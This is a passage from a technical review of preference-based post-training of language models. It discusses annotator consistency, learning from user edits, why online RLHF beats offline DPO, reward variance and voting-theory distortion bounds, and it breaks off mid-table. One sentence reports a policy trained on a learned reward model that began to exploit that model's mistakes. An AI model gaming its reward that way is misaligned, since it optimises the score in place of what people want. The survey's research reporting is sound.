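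Comparisons aren't very consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of model answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers tested their models only on the comparisons where one answer was first called much better. Yang and colleagues report similar agreement between lawyers, who matched the majority of their peers in 66.2% of cases.

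For some qualities, comparisons can be less reliable than ratings. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) assessed whether replies were reasonable, which people in its pilot mostly treated as a yes-or-no question. The researchers concluded that making people choose the more reasonable of two acceptable replies added noise and lowered agreement, so they used a yes-or-no score. Ratings are also easier to collect from ordinary users, who normally see one answer at a time. Lambert lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons among the most common ways to collect feedback from users.

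Overall, the evidence favours comparisons for speed and, less strongly, for consistency, but it doesn't isolate the kind of bias in Ji and colleagues' model. A cleaner test would have the same people rate and compare the same model answers, then repeat both several days later. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) released 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of open-ended answers, with 25 ratings for each rated answer. Researchers could at least use these to check how much people disagree under each method.

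### One edit as a demonstration, a preference or a cost

Demonstrations differ from comparisons and ratings because someone has to write the answer. Editing a model's draft is easier than writing one from scratch. When a writing assistant drafts an email and the user corrects it, the corrected text is a demonstration. It also forms a preference pair with the original draft, much as DITTO paired a person's writing with the model's. The number of changes works like a rating of the draft, where more changes mean a lower rating.

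Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, prove a bound for each use of the data. Let γ be the lowest probability that an edit produces the ideal answer, and let D be the distance between the reference model and the ideal policy, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The number of edits that is enough to bring the loss down to ε is proportional to the following, where N is the number of candidate policies and the formulas leave out the required confidence:

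- Demonstrations: log N / ε², but with a remaining loss of up to about (1 − γ) × D that more data can't remove.
- Preferences, using DPO: C × log N / (β² × s² × ε²), with no remaining loss. C measures coverage, and s is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest reward gap the policies allow.
- Costs: log N / ε² plus a term that grows with the complexity of the cost function and with how poorly the data cover the ideal policy.

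The remaining loss arises because a model that imitates the edited texts can only be as good as they are. Suppose D is 0.5. If users turn any draft into the ideal answer 90% of the time, their edited texts are within 0.05 of the ideal policy. If they do so only 10% of the time, the distance may be as large as 0.45, and a model that copies the edits perfectly will be just as far away. DPO uses only the direction of each edit, so it can in principle get closer to the ideal policy than the users' edits did.

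Learning from demonstrations therefore works best when users fully correct the draft or the model was already close to ideal. Learning from preferences works best when users fix only part of the draft and the data cover the candidate policies well. Learning from the amount of editing works best when coverage is too poor for DPO but still includes the ideal policy's answers, and when that amount is easy to predict.

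The bounds don't support Misra and colleagues' further claim that, with good coverage, DPO can learn from far fewer edits than imitation. C is at least 1 if the reference model is among the candidates, and s is never more than 0.25. With β = 0.1 and a largest gap of 5, DPO's bound is more than two million times the bound for demonstrations, leaving aside constants that the paper doesn't give. DPO's advantage in theory is that it has no remaining loss. Its bound also assumes that users change one text into another more often than the reverse in proportion to how much the ideal policy favours the second. This assumption makes the edits behave like Bradley-Terry comparisons.

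The researchers tested demonstrations and preferences with simulated users. Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and Qwen 3 32B edited them to suit hidden tastes. A "strong" user corrected everything, while a "weak" user corrected a random part. The table shows how much a strong user then had to edit each trained model's answers, as a fraction of their length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
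|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO, edited over original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, SFT did worse with a weak user's edits, and DPO did better than SFT in that case. But the results for summaries varied widely between runs. When a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user at test time, DPO kept its advantage for emails but not for summaries.

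The theory doesn't explain why DPO on a strong user's summaries was worse than no training. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, even after the researchers tuned the settings, and the repetition had to be trimmed before scoring. When the SFT loss was added to DPO, summaries needed less than half as much editing as with either method alone. On a weak user's emails, the combination did worse than DPO alone. The researchers did not test learning from costs because the method in their theorem is too hard to implement.

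## Why a reward model and fresh samples help

DPO and RLHF can start from the same preference pairs, but RLHF also trains a reward model on them and uses it to score fresh answers from the policy. In practice RLHF usually produces the better policy, even though it takes more compute and its reward model gets all its information about preferences from those same pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two methods give the same result under ideal conditions, then run experiments in which RLHF clearly does better, and try to explain why the theory and the experiments differ.

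### A proof that the detour changes nothing

If a policy can represent any set of probabilities, the derivation of DPO implies that RLHF and direct fitting lead to the same policy. Swamy and colleagues extend this result to networks that can't represent every function. They mainly assume that the available reward models and policies express the same set of rewards, where a policy's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy then minimise the same loss over the same set, so both produce the same reward function. RLHF then turns this function into a policy by searching for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that the rewards imply. Direct fitting has already found that distribution, so the smallest divergence is zero and the two methods give the same policy.

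The result holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage, if each method finds its exact optimum. If the formula includes a reference model, the network must also be able to represent the best-fitting policies.

A more general argument uses the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing data cannot add information about their source. The reward model is computed from the preference pairs, and sampling from the policy involves no new human judgments, so neither step can add information about what people prefer.

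A similar result holds for demonstrations. SPIN, a 2024 method, trains a model to prefer each demonstration to an answer the model has just written, much as DITTO does. Swamy and colleagues prove that if SPIN uses a linear loss instead of the sigmoid, its expected gradient is exactly that of SFT. The model's own samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, because the model's probabilities always add up to 1. For example, if a model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, raising the score for "yes" increases the log-probability of "yes" at a rate of 0.2 and reduces that of "no" at a rate of 0.8. Averaged over the model's own answers, the change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

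This proof makes no assumption about what the network can represent, but it requires samples from the current model. DITTO used DPO's sigmoid loss and kept its samples for a while before replacing them, so its advantage over SFT doesn't contradict the theorem.

### The same comparisons, used twice

To test the equivalence, Swamy and colleagues used about 93,000 training comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' public Reddit summary data. They trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each policy and reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same pairs. The reward model differed from the policy only in its final layer.

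For online training, the researchers sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new preference pair. They ran DPO on these pairs so that the offline and online runs shared an optimiser. They repeated the training with three random seeds, and GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts.

Online DPO won more often than offline DPO after the same number of training steps, and its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the amount of preference data varied. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgements. The policy improved on the training objective too, which combines fit to the human comparisons with closeness to the reference model, so the result doesn't depend only on GPT-4o's judgements.

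The paper describes the training data as the only difference between the offline and online runs, but its appendix mentions another. Online training multiplied the model's logits (the raw scores behind its token probabilities) by ten to match the low-randomness setting used for sampling. This scaling probably didn't cause the online advantage, since the advantage disappeared in later tests that used the same sampling procedure.

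### Explanations that fall short

Fresh samples may help because a policy learns more from feedback on answers it is likely to give. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model supplies all of this feedback, and that one could in theory compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling from the policy. Their objection concerns the information available, but real training may not extract everything the preference pairs contain, and fresh samples could help it extract more.

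Song and colleagues argued that DPO needs wide coverage to stay near the reference model. Swamy, who also worked on the study, still thinks this contributes but doubts that it is the whole explanation. Adding a KL penalty to DPO did not close the gap with PPO. SimPO, an offline method with no reference model in its loss, has also done well on several benchmarks, which would be surprising if drifting from the reference model were what made offline methods worse. SimPO is only a partial counterexample, because a short run with a low learning rate can keep a model near its starting point without any penalty, and good benchmark scores don't show that SimPO matches online training.

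Fresh samples might also make it easier to find a good policy, even if they are redundant, just as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier even though it already had only one solution. To test this, the researchers added prompts from the SFT dataset, generated answers and labelled them with the reward model. This nearly tripled the training set but barely improved the win rate. Adding more redundant samples evidently doesn't keep helping, but the original set may already have provided all the benefit that redundant samples can.

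Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The Reddit comparisons include summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. Online DPO still improved the policy already trained with offline DPO, but when it started from the SFT model, it only matched offline DPO. They find this tie unsurprising, because the reward model was just relabelling the same kind of answers. But it suggests that part of online DPO's usual advantage comes from where the answers originate, since the advantage disappeared once the offline pairs also came from the SFT model.

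Finally, reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar answers. The researchers compared an ordinary reward model with the rewards implied by a policy, both with and without a reference model. The ordinary one was best at predicting held-out human choices and at picking good summaries from a large batch of new samples. But the held-out choices came from the same source as the training data, so unfamiliar answers can't explain why it predicted them better. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers trained the ordinary reward models with a learning rate ten times higher than the policies'.

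### Judging can be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, which is the idea that for many problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but to produce that route, a policy has to pick the right direction at every point.

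A smaller example can be worked out in full. Suppose every answer is a string of ten letters, each a or b, and people like strings with exactly five a's. A judge only has to count. A writer that produces all the good strings equally often needs the right probability for each letter:

- At the start, the next letter should be a half the time.
- After "aaab", two of the remaining six letters must be a, so the probability is 1/3.
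- After "abbb", four of the remaining six must be a, so it is 2/3.
- After five a's, it is zero.

If we count only the a's and b's so far, there are 35 such situations. Every choice has to account for all the ways the string could still end.

A table of rewards for all 1,024 complete strings can express the same preferences as a table of next-letter probabilities for all 1,023 unfinished ones, so the equivalence theorem applies. But the correct reward table contains only two values, one for good strings and one for bad, while the correct policy table contains many. If training tends to find simple patterns first, a reward model should learn the rule from fewer comparisons than a policy would. Reinforcement learning can then compute the 35 probabilities without more data.

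Training a reward model and sampling from the policy adds no information about preferences, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality, but it restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the reinforcement learning step is exact, RLHF finds the policy in this restricted set that best fits the comparisons. Whether the restriction helps depends on whether the true reward is simple.

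### Tests meant to remove the gap

The researchers found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several sampled summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. A much larger reward model did no better. So judging these summaries doesn't seem to need a large model, although this doesn't show how large a model has to be to write them.

They then looked for tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. Choosing so few words involves little planning for reinforcement learning to improve. Online DPO's win rate was at most about one percentage point higher than offline DPO's.

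In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary for each post, and a model that knew it could write it out. Online DPO did not improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

The explanation predicts both results, but so do other explanations. There are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than full ones, so a preference dataset covers them more easily and fresh samples add less. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to predict the wording of a summary it wasn't given. Any account in which online training needs a good reward model would predict failure there.

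The explanation also implies that the online advantage should disappear with enough data, because the comparisons alone would eventually determine the right policy. But the lead held steady at 10 to 12 points. Swamy and colleagues reply that the available dataset is probably far too small, which is possible but leaves the prediction untested. They claim only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against the others, which they say are hard to rule out. They also concede that the Bradley-Terry model, which their proofs use, is unreasonable for judgements pooled across annotators. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports their explanation but treats the relative merits of SFT and reinforcement learning as an open question.

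### A policy can judge what it cannot write

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the better predictions of ordinary reward models do not support the generation-verification explanation. A policy used as a judge is also a generator, but it does not have to generate correct answers to judge them correctly. DPO scores an answer by how much its probability has risen relative to the reference model, so a policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while correct answers remain extremely unlikely.

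One proof shows that a policy can learn to rank correct answers higher by a margin of δ without multiplying their total probability by more than exp(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and β = 0.5, that factor is about 7.4. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still find a correct answer only about seven times in a billion.

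The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained as a policy, generated no valid routes, even though it told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks. An ordinary reward model was 98.0% accurate.

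Policies are usually weak judges of answers, which Razin and colleagues attribute to their reliance on particular words. An ordinary reward model scores its internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. A policy's score comes from the probabilities of individual tokens, so making "Certainly" more likely as the first word leaves less probability for "Yes", even if people would like both answers equally.

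In a small experiment, the researchers trained models to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement. The ordinary reward models and the policies both ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models were still always right, but the policies were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

The effect was smaller with realistic data. The table shows average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback.

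| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | Policy used as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same test with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The policies did better on mathematics and code, so an ordinary reward model isn't always the better judge. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. They measured only how well models judge, so they accept that the generation-verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO.

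Their result suggests another way a reward model and fresh samples could work together. If what the policy learns from DPO is tied to the wording of the recorded answers, a reward model that responds more to meaning can apply the same preferences to the policy's own wording. The policy is then trained on the words it actually uses.

### How much the reward model contributes by itself

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried using a reward model without fresh samples, which Swamy and colleagues had not done. They relabelled Anthropic's public preference data with a reward model based on Mistral 7B, treating its labels as the "true" preferences, and also used it to judge the results. They trained Pythia models with 1.4B and 2.8B parameters, using the same learning rate for policies and reward models.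 Three rounds of online DPO again beat offline DPO at both sizes.

The DP3O method keeps the original pairs but changes the labels. It fits a reward model to the pairs, then trains the policy to match both the recorded choices and the reward model's predicted probabilities. If two answers are almost equally good, the recorded choice may be nearly random, but ordinary DPO treats one answer as the winner. A predicted probability of 52% pushes the policy much less strongly to favor one answer.

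The table shows average win rates for the 2.8B model against two sets of answers. In the noisy tests, the researchers reversed 30% or 45% of the preferences at random.

| Method | Clean labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed | Training time, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.9 hours |
| DP3O, no fresh samples | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.6 hours |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.7 hours |

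With clean labels, using the reward model's probabilities closed about half of the gap without fresh answers. Online DPO was still 4.7 points ahead, so the fresh answers probably helped too, although Zhang and colleagues call the two methods comparable.

The noisy tests show how much online training depends on the reward model's accuracy. With 45% of the preferences reversed, the reward model learned little that was reliable, and each further round of online DPO made the policy worse. DP3O was less vulnerable because it uses the reward model's probabilities, which are near 50% when the model is uncertain, whereas online DPO always treats one response as the winner and the other as the loser.

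The study also casts doubt on the main assumption of the equivalence theorem. When trained on randomly reversed labels, a policy could memorise them all, but a reward model with the same underlying network and training settings stayed at chance. So the two don't learn the same functions in practice, even when they differ only in their final layer. This fits the idea that a reward model restricts the search to simpler rules, but the restriction may come from the network's design and have little to do with whether judging is easier than writing.

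Larger models may gain less from online training. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer code and compared DPO with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method. GRPO's lead in choosing the best of several programs shrank from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 points at 14 billion. Part of the gap at small sizes arose because the DPO models often gave verdicts that software couldn't parse. Unlike in the Reddit experiment, fresh samples bring new information here, because RLVR can check each new verdict against a known result.

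### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly may train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the speed of reinforcement learning also depends on reward variance, which is how much the scores differ among answers the policy is likely to give.

Suppose a policy picks each of two answers half the time. Training pushes it towards the better answer in proportion to the difference in their scores, so a gap of 0.02 gives a push 50 times weaker than a gap of 1, even though the reward model ranks the answers correctly in both cases. A reward model whose scores vary widely overall can still give a weak push if its extreme scores go only to answers the policy almost never produces.

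The researchers prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. They also construct a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the policy arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly because it gives one good answer a very high reward. This second proof assumes a policy with a separate adjustable score for every possible answer, and both proofs assume exact gradients, which real training can only estimate from samples.

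In an experiment with Pythia 2.8B, researchers used an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained other reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of UltraFeedback answers and the policy's own answers. They also made a version of the true reward that kept all answers in the same order but moved their scores closer together. The table gives the variance after all scores were put on a common scale.

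| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

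The squeezed reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward model even worked better than the true reward, but it lost this advantage with longer training as the policy began to exploit its mistakes. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow.

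A reward model trained on comparisons of the policy's own answers had twice the variance of one trained on UltraFeedback, and was more accurate on those answers. This is a reason to collect new judgements as a model changes, rather than only reusing old ones to score fresh samples. The UltraFeedback-trained model would look better on a standard benchmark, because these benchmarks usually test answers from other models. In a further experiment with public reward models, the best choice also depended on the starting policy.

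The variance result doesn't directly explain Swamy and colleagues' findings, because their online DPO used only the order of the scores. But Guo, Li and colleagues derive a similar limit for DPO in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025). They sample several answers to a prompt, predict how often each would be preferred to each of the others, and calculate the variance of those predictions. If the predictions are all close to 50%, the variance is near zero and the prompt can produce only a small training update. "Are you an AI assistant?" is such a prompt, since nearly all the answers mean the same thing.

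Guo and colleagues got better results from training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance than from training on the full dataset. They describe the labels in that test as human, although UltraFeedback's judgements come from GPT-4. A developer could use the same calculation to choose prompts before paying annotators, but would need a reward model to make the predictions. Prompts on which that model is confidently wrong would also score highly.

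## Impossibility results: what rankings cannot convey

Rankings don't record how much better one answer is than another, so even perfect comparisons may fail to identify the best policy, as Wang and colleagues showed. Later theorems quantify how much a developer can lose as a result, and how much more can be lost when annotators want different things. These theorems describe worst cases, so their practical importance depends on how closely real training resembles those cases.

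### Choosing among abilities with rankings alone

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats a pretrained model as a collection of m abilities, such as solving a problem directly or checking every step. It assumes that later training adds no abilities and only changes which one the model uses for which prompt, an assumption similar to the superficial alignment hypothesis. The model sorts prompts into internal categories and picks an ability for each category, possibly at random. There are far more possible prompts than categories, so the model has to treat many different prompts alike.

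Each ability has a utility on each prompt, a number that measures how good its answer is. The developer wants the highest average utility but sees only rankings. The data are otherwise ideal, because the rankings contain no mistakes and the developer can collect unlimited new comparisons of anything the model can produce.

The table shows a version of the paper's smallest example, in which the model can't tell three prompts apart and must use the same ability for all three. An ability earns two rank points on a prompt for the best answer, one for the middle answer and none for the worst.

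| | Ability A | Ability B | Ability C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Rank points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

C is the best choice even though it never gives the best answer to any single prompt, but A gets the most rank points. RLHF would also pick A, because it favours the option that wins the most pooled comparisons.

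Using the same rankings more cleverly would not solve the problem. If C's utilities were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, every ranking would stay the same, but C's total would be 0.7 and A would be the right choice by a wide margin. The loss in the example is modest, since C's total is only 15% higher than A's. It also depends on the model's limits. A model that could tell the prompts apart could learn from rankings alone to use A for the first two and B for the last, for a total of 3.

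### How the loss grows with the number of abilities

Zhao and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, a term from voting theory for the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the trained model reaches. They prove that for any pretrained model and any training method that uses only rankings, some set of utilities makes the distortion at least of order √m.

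Suppose there are 100 abilities and the prompts fall into ten equal groups. Ability 1 gives the best answer on prompts in the first group, ability 2 on prompts in the second, and so on. Zhao and colleagues prove that one can always form such groups so that the model's internal categories barely separate them. The model therefore has to use roughly the same mixture of abilities for all ten.

These rankings could arise even if only one group has much at stake. For that group, the best ability is worth about 1 and the others about 0, while for the other nine groups every ability is worth about 0.01. The developer can't tell which group this is. Dividing the model's answers evenly among the ten favourites gives an average utility of 0.019. Always using that group's favourite would give 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 abilities and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a ratio of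 about 51.

The theorem covers a very broad range of models and methods, but it assumes worst-case utilities. It doesn't show that ordinary goals, such as writing clear summaries, have utilities like these. The formula also can't be used to estimate the loss for a real model, because nobody knows how to count a language model's abilities. The theorem does show that collecting more comparisons, or collecting them online, can't always make up for not knowing how strong the preferences are.

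### Why reasoning might suffer

Zhao and colleagues argue that the problem is most serious for reasoning. Reasoning models often backtrack: they stop, doubt an earlier step and try again. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers, and it classified the vast majority as useless. But a model that can't reliably detect its mistakes may have to backtrack too often in order to backtrack when it matters. Backtracking is then like ability C, which is rarely the best choice on a particular prompt but is good overall.

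Suppose a direct answer is right on 70% of problems and a backtracking answer is always right. A right direct answer scores 1, a backtracking answer scores 0.95 because the reader has to read needless checks, and a wrong answer scores 0. Backtracking has the higher average score, 0.95 against 0.70, yet an accurate annotator would prefer the direct answer on 70% of problems.

One experiment tested whether annotators dislike backtracking, using 50 questions from two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench. For each question, two correct answers were selected from many samples, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, both with OpenAI's labelling instructions for InstructGPT and with a short request to pick the better response.

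Only a model judged these answers, and people might have different preferences. The backtracking answers were also longer, and the human annotators in Stiennon and colleagues' study tended to favour longer summaries. Because both answers were always correct, the test leaves out cases where backtracking corrects a mistake, so it can't show whether the penalty for backtracking outweighs the benefit. The researchers didn't train a model on the resulting preferences. Their evidence supports one step of the argument, that a judge may penalise a useful habit when it isn't needed.

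### Recovering the missing sizes

One reply is that real annotators are noisy, and how often they choose one answer over another indicates how strongly they prefer it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C would beat A on prompt 3 more often than A beats C on prompt 1, because the gap is 0.5 on prompt 3 and only 0.1 on prompt 1. With enough repeated comparisons on each prompt, a developer could estimate the gaps, add them up and correctly choose C. The positive theorems of Zhu and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues rely on noise in this way.

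Zhao and colleagues doubt that, in practice, noise in annotators' choices reveals so much about the strength of their preferences. An annotator who cares little about tidiness may still notice and choose the tidier answer every time. These consistent choices would then look like a strong preference, and the same problem would arise with backtracking.

The exact form of the noise matters too. Zhao and colleagues consider annotators who prefer answer a to answer b with probability

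u(a) / (u(a) + u(b))

where u is utility. This is also a Bradley-Terry model, but with the logarithm of utility as the reward. Suppose A and B are worth 0.9 and 0.3 on one prompt, and 0.01 and 0.03 on another. A wins 75% of comparisons on the first prompt and B wins 75% on the second, so the two abilities look equally good, although A's average utility is nearly three times B's. The win rates reveal ratios within a prompt but not which prompt has more at stake. For this kind of noise, the researchers prove that the distortion can be at least of order m, which is worse than the √m bound for noiseless rankings. The difference arises because the √m theorem requires the utilities on each prompt to add up to 1, so no prompt can have much less at stake overall than another.

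The other reply is to collect some cardinal feedback, which gives amounts. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem from voting theory that adding about log² m cardinal queries to the rankings is enough to reduce the distortion to a constant. For 100 abilities, log² m is about 21. They don't specify whether this is a total or a number for each prompt, which greatly affects how much feedback is needed. The theorem also concerns an ordinary election with one winner, whereas their model can use different abilities for different categories of prompt.

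Still, the practical advice is sensible. Annotators could flag especially poor answers or say how strong a preference is, as many already do when they mark one answer "much better". Reducing those grades to wins and losses discards some of the information the theorem requires. Where success is nearly all-or-nothing, a developer could instead tell annotators to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the backtracking example, the 70% of problems that both methods solve would become ties, and backtracking would win the rest. Both remedies assume that people can judge degrees of quality well enough, and the evidence on human ratings gives some reason for caution.

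### How pooled comparisons become a vote

In Zhao and colleagues' model, prompts are treated as voters and abilities as candidates. The same mathematics applies when the voters are people who disagree about which answer is best. Standard RLHF fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons, so it has to combine their conflicting preferences into one ranking of the answers.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that the resulting order is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. The reason lies in the way that maximum likelihood fits the rewards. Suppose annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, and let p(x,y) be the share who prefer x to y. At the best fit, every answer x satisfies

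sum over y of sigmoid(r(x) − r(y)) = sum over y of p(x,y)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for x, and the right side is the actual number. If the prediction were too low, raising r(x) would improve the fit. If we count each answer as tying with itself, every answer faces the same opponents, so a higher reward always means more predicted wins. The rewards therefore rank answers by their number of wins, which is the Borda score.

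*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with five people choosing a colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. A majority puts blue first, so blue beats each other colour by three votes to two. But if a colour gets a point each time a person prefers it to another colour, red gets 7 points (five over green and two over blue), blue gets 6 and green gets 2. RLHF therefore gives red the highest reward.

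The table compares the real preferences with those the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts. The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Blue preferred to red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue preferred to green | 60% | 78% |
| Red preferred to green | 100% | 82% |

The model matches each colour's total number of wins but predicts the wrong winner between red and blue. If the reference model gives the colours equal probability, a policy trained with a KL penalty of 1 produces red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. As the penalty weakens, the policy moves towards producing only red.

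Without green, blue would win by three votes to two. Nobody likes green best, but everyone ranks it just below red. It therefore acts as a slightly worse copy of red, which gives red extra wins and changes the winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such clone effects among the failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. They could matter in practice, since a model often produces several similar answers to the same prompt. Sampling more versions of one answer may change which answer wins, even if nobody's opinion changes.

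Red isn't obviously the wrong choice. If each person's favourite is worth 1, their second choice 0.5 and their last choice 0, red has a total utility of 3.5 and blue has 3. If the three people who like blue best value red at only 0.1, blue wins by 3 to 2.3. The rankings are the same in both cases, so deciding whose preferences should prevail again requires information about strength that rankings leave out. The Borda count favours widely acceptable second choices, so it could also make a model's answers feel like a safe average, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests, even when no developer intended that.

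### Which voting rules RLHF can satisfy

In social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their preferences, researchers often judge a voting rule by axioms, which are properties that any reasonable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the reward model scores it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a single consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces that ranking.

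The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, which is why red finishes above green. It violates pairwise majority consistency, because the majority's verdicts in the colour example fit the ranking blue, red, green, and the Borda count gives a different one. The equivalence with the Borda count also requires a reward model that can give each answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* points out that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can't reproduce the Borda count in general. Zhu and colleagues proved their theorems for this restricted kind of model, so the Borda count's good properties don't automatically carry over to it.

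*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) emphasises that elections and preference data also differ in important ways. Voters usually consider a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas annotators see a few of the countless possible answers. The reward model has to generalise from those few to the rest.

### How much average utility disagreement can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether a trained model at least gives its users high utility on average. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and makes noisy comparisons according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

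P(x preferred to y) = sigmoid(λ × (u(x) − u(y)))

The parameter λ measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. At λ = 5, a user for whom one answer is worth 1 and the other 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If a developer could ask the same user the same question many times, they could infer that user's utilities, up to a constant, from the win rates. Real datasets pool a few comparisons from each of many people, and Gölz and colleagues show that this can make it impossible to identify the best answer, however many people take part.

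Suppose λ = 5, and 20% of users value a special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group prefers the special answer 99.3% of the time and the second group 38% of the time. The average across all users is 50%, so the special answer ties with every other one. The other answers also tie among themselves, because nobody has a preference between them. A developer who collects one comparison from each user will see every pair of answers split about evenly, even though the special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08.

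The enthusiasts lose out because of the sigmoid's shape. A gap of 1 is ten times as large as a gap of 0.1, but it moves a user's win rate only about four times as far from 50%. By making the majority's preference even weaker, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method that gets one comparison per user has a distortion of at least

F = (λ / 2) × (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

when there are many possible answers. F is about 1.08 at λ = 1, 2.5 at λ = 5 and 5 at λ = 10. More reliable choices make the bound worse, because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. If users each made several comparisons and the developer kept track of who made which, a more elaborate method might spot the enthusiasts. The bound still applies to RLHF in that case, and to any other method that gives little probability to an answer that loses to all the others.

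The table compares the methods. "KL limit" means the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least F | at least F |
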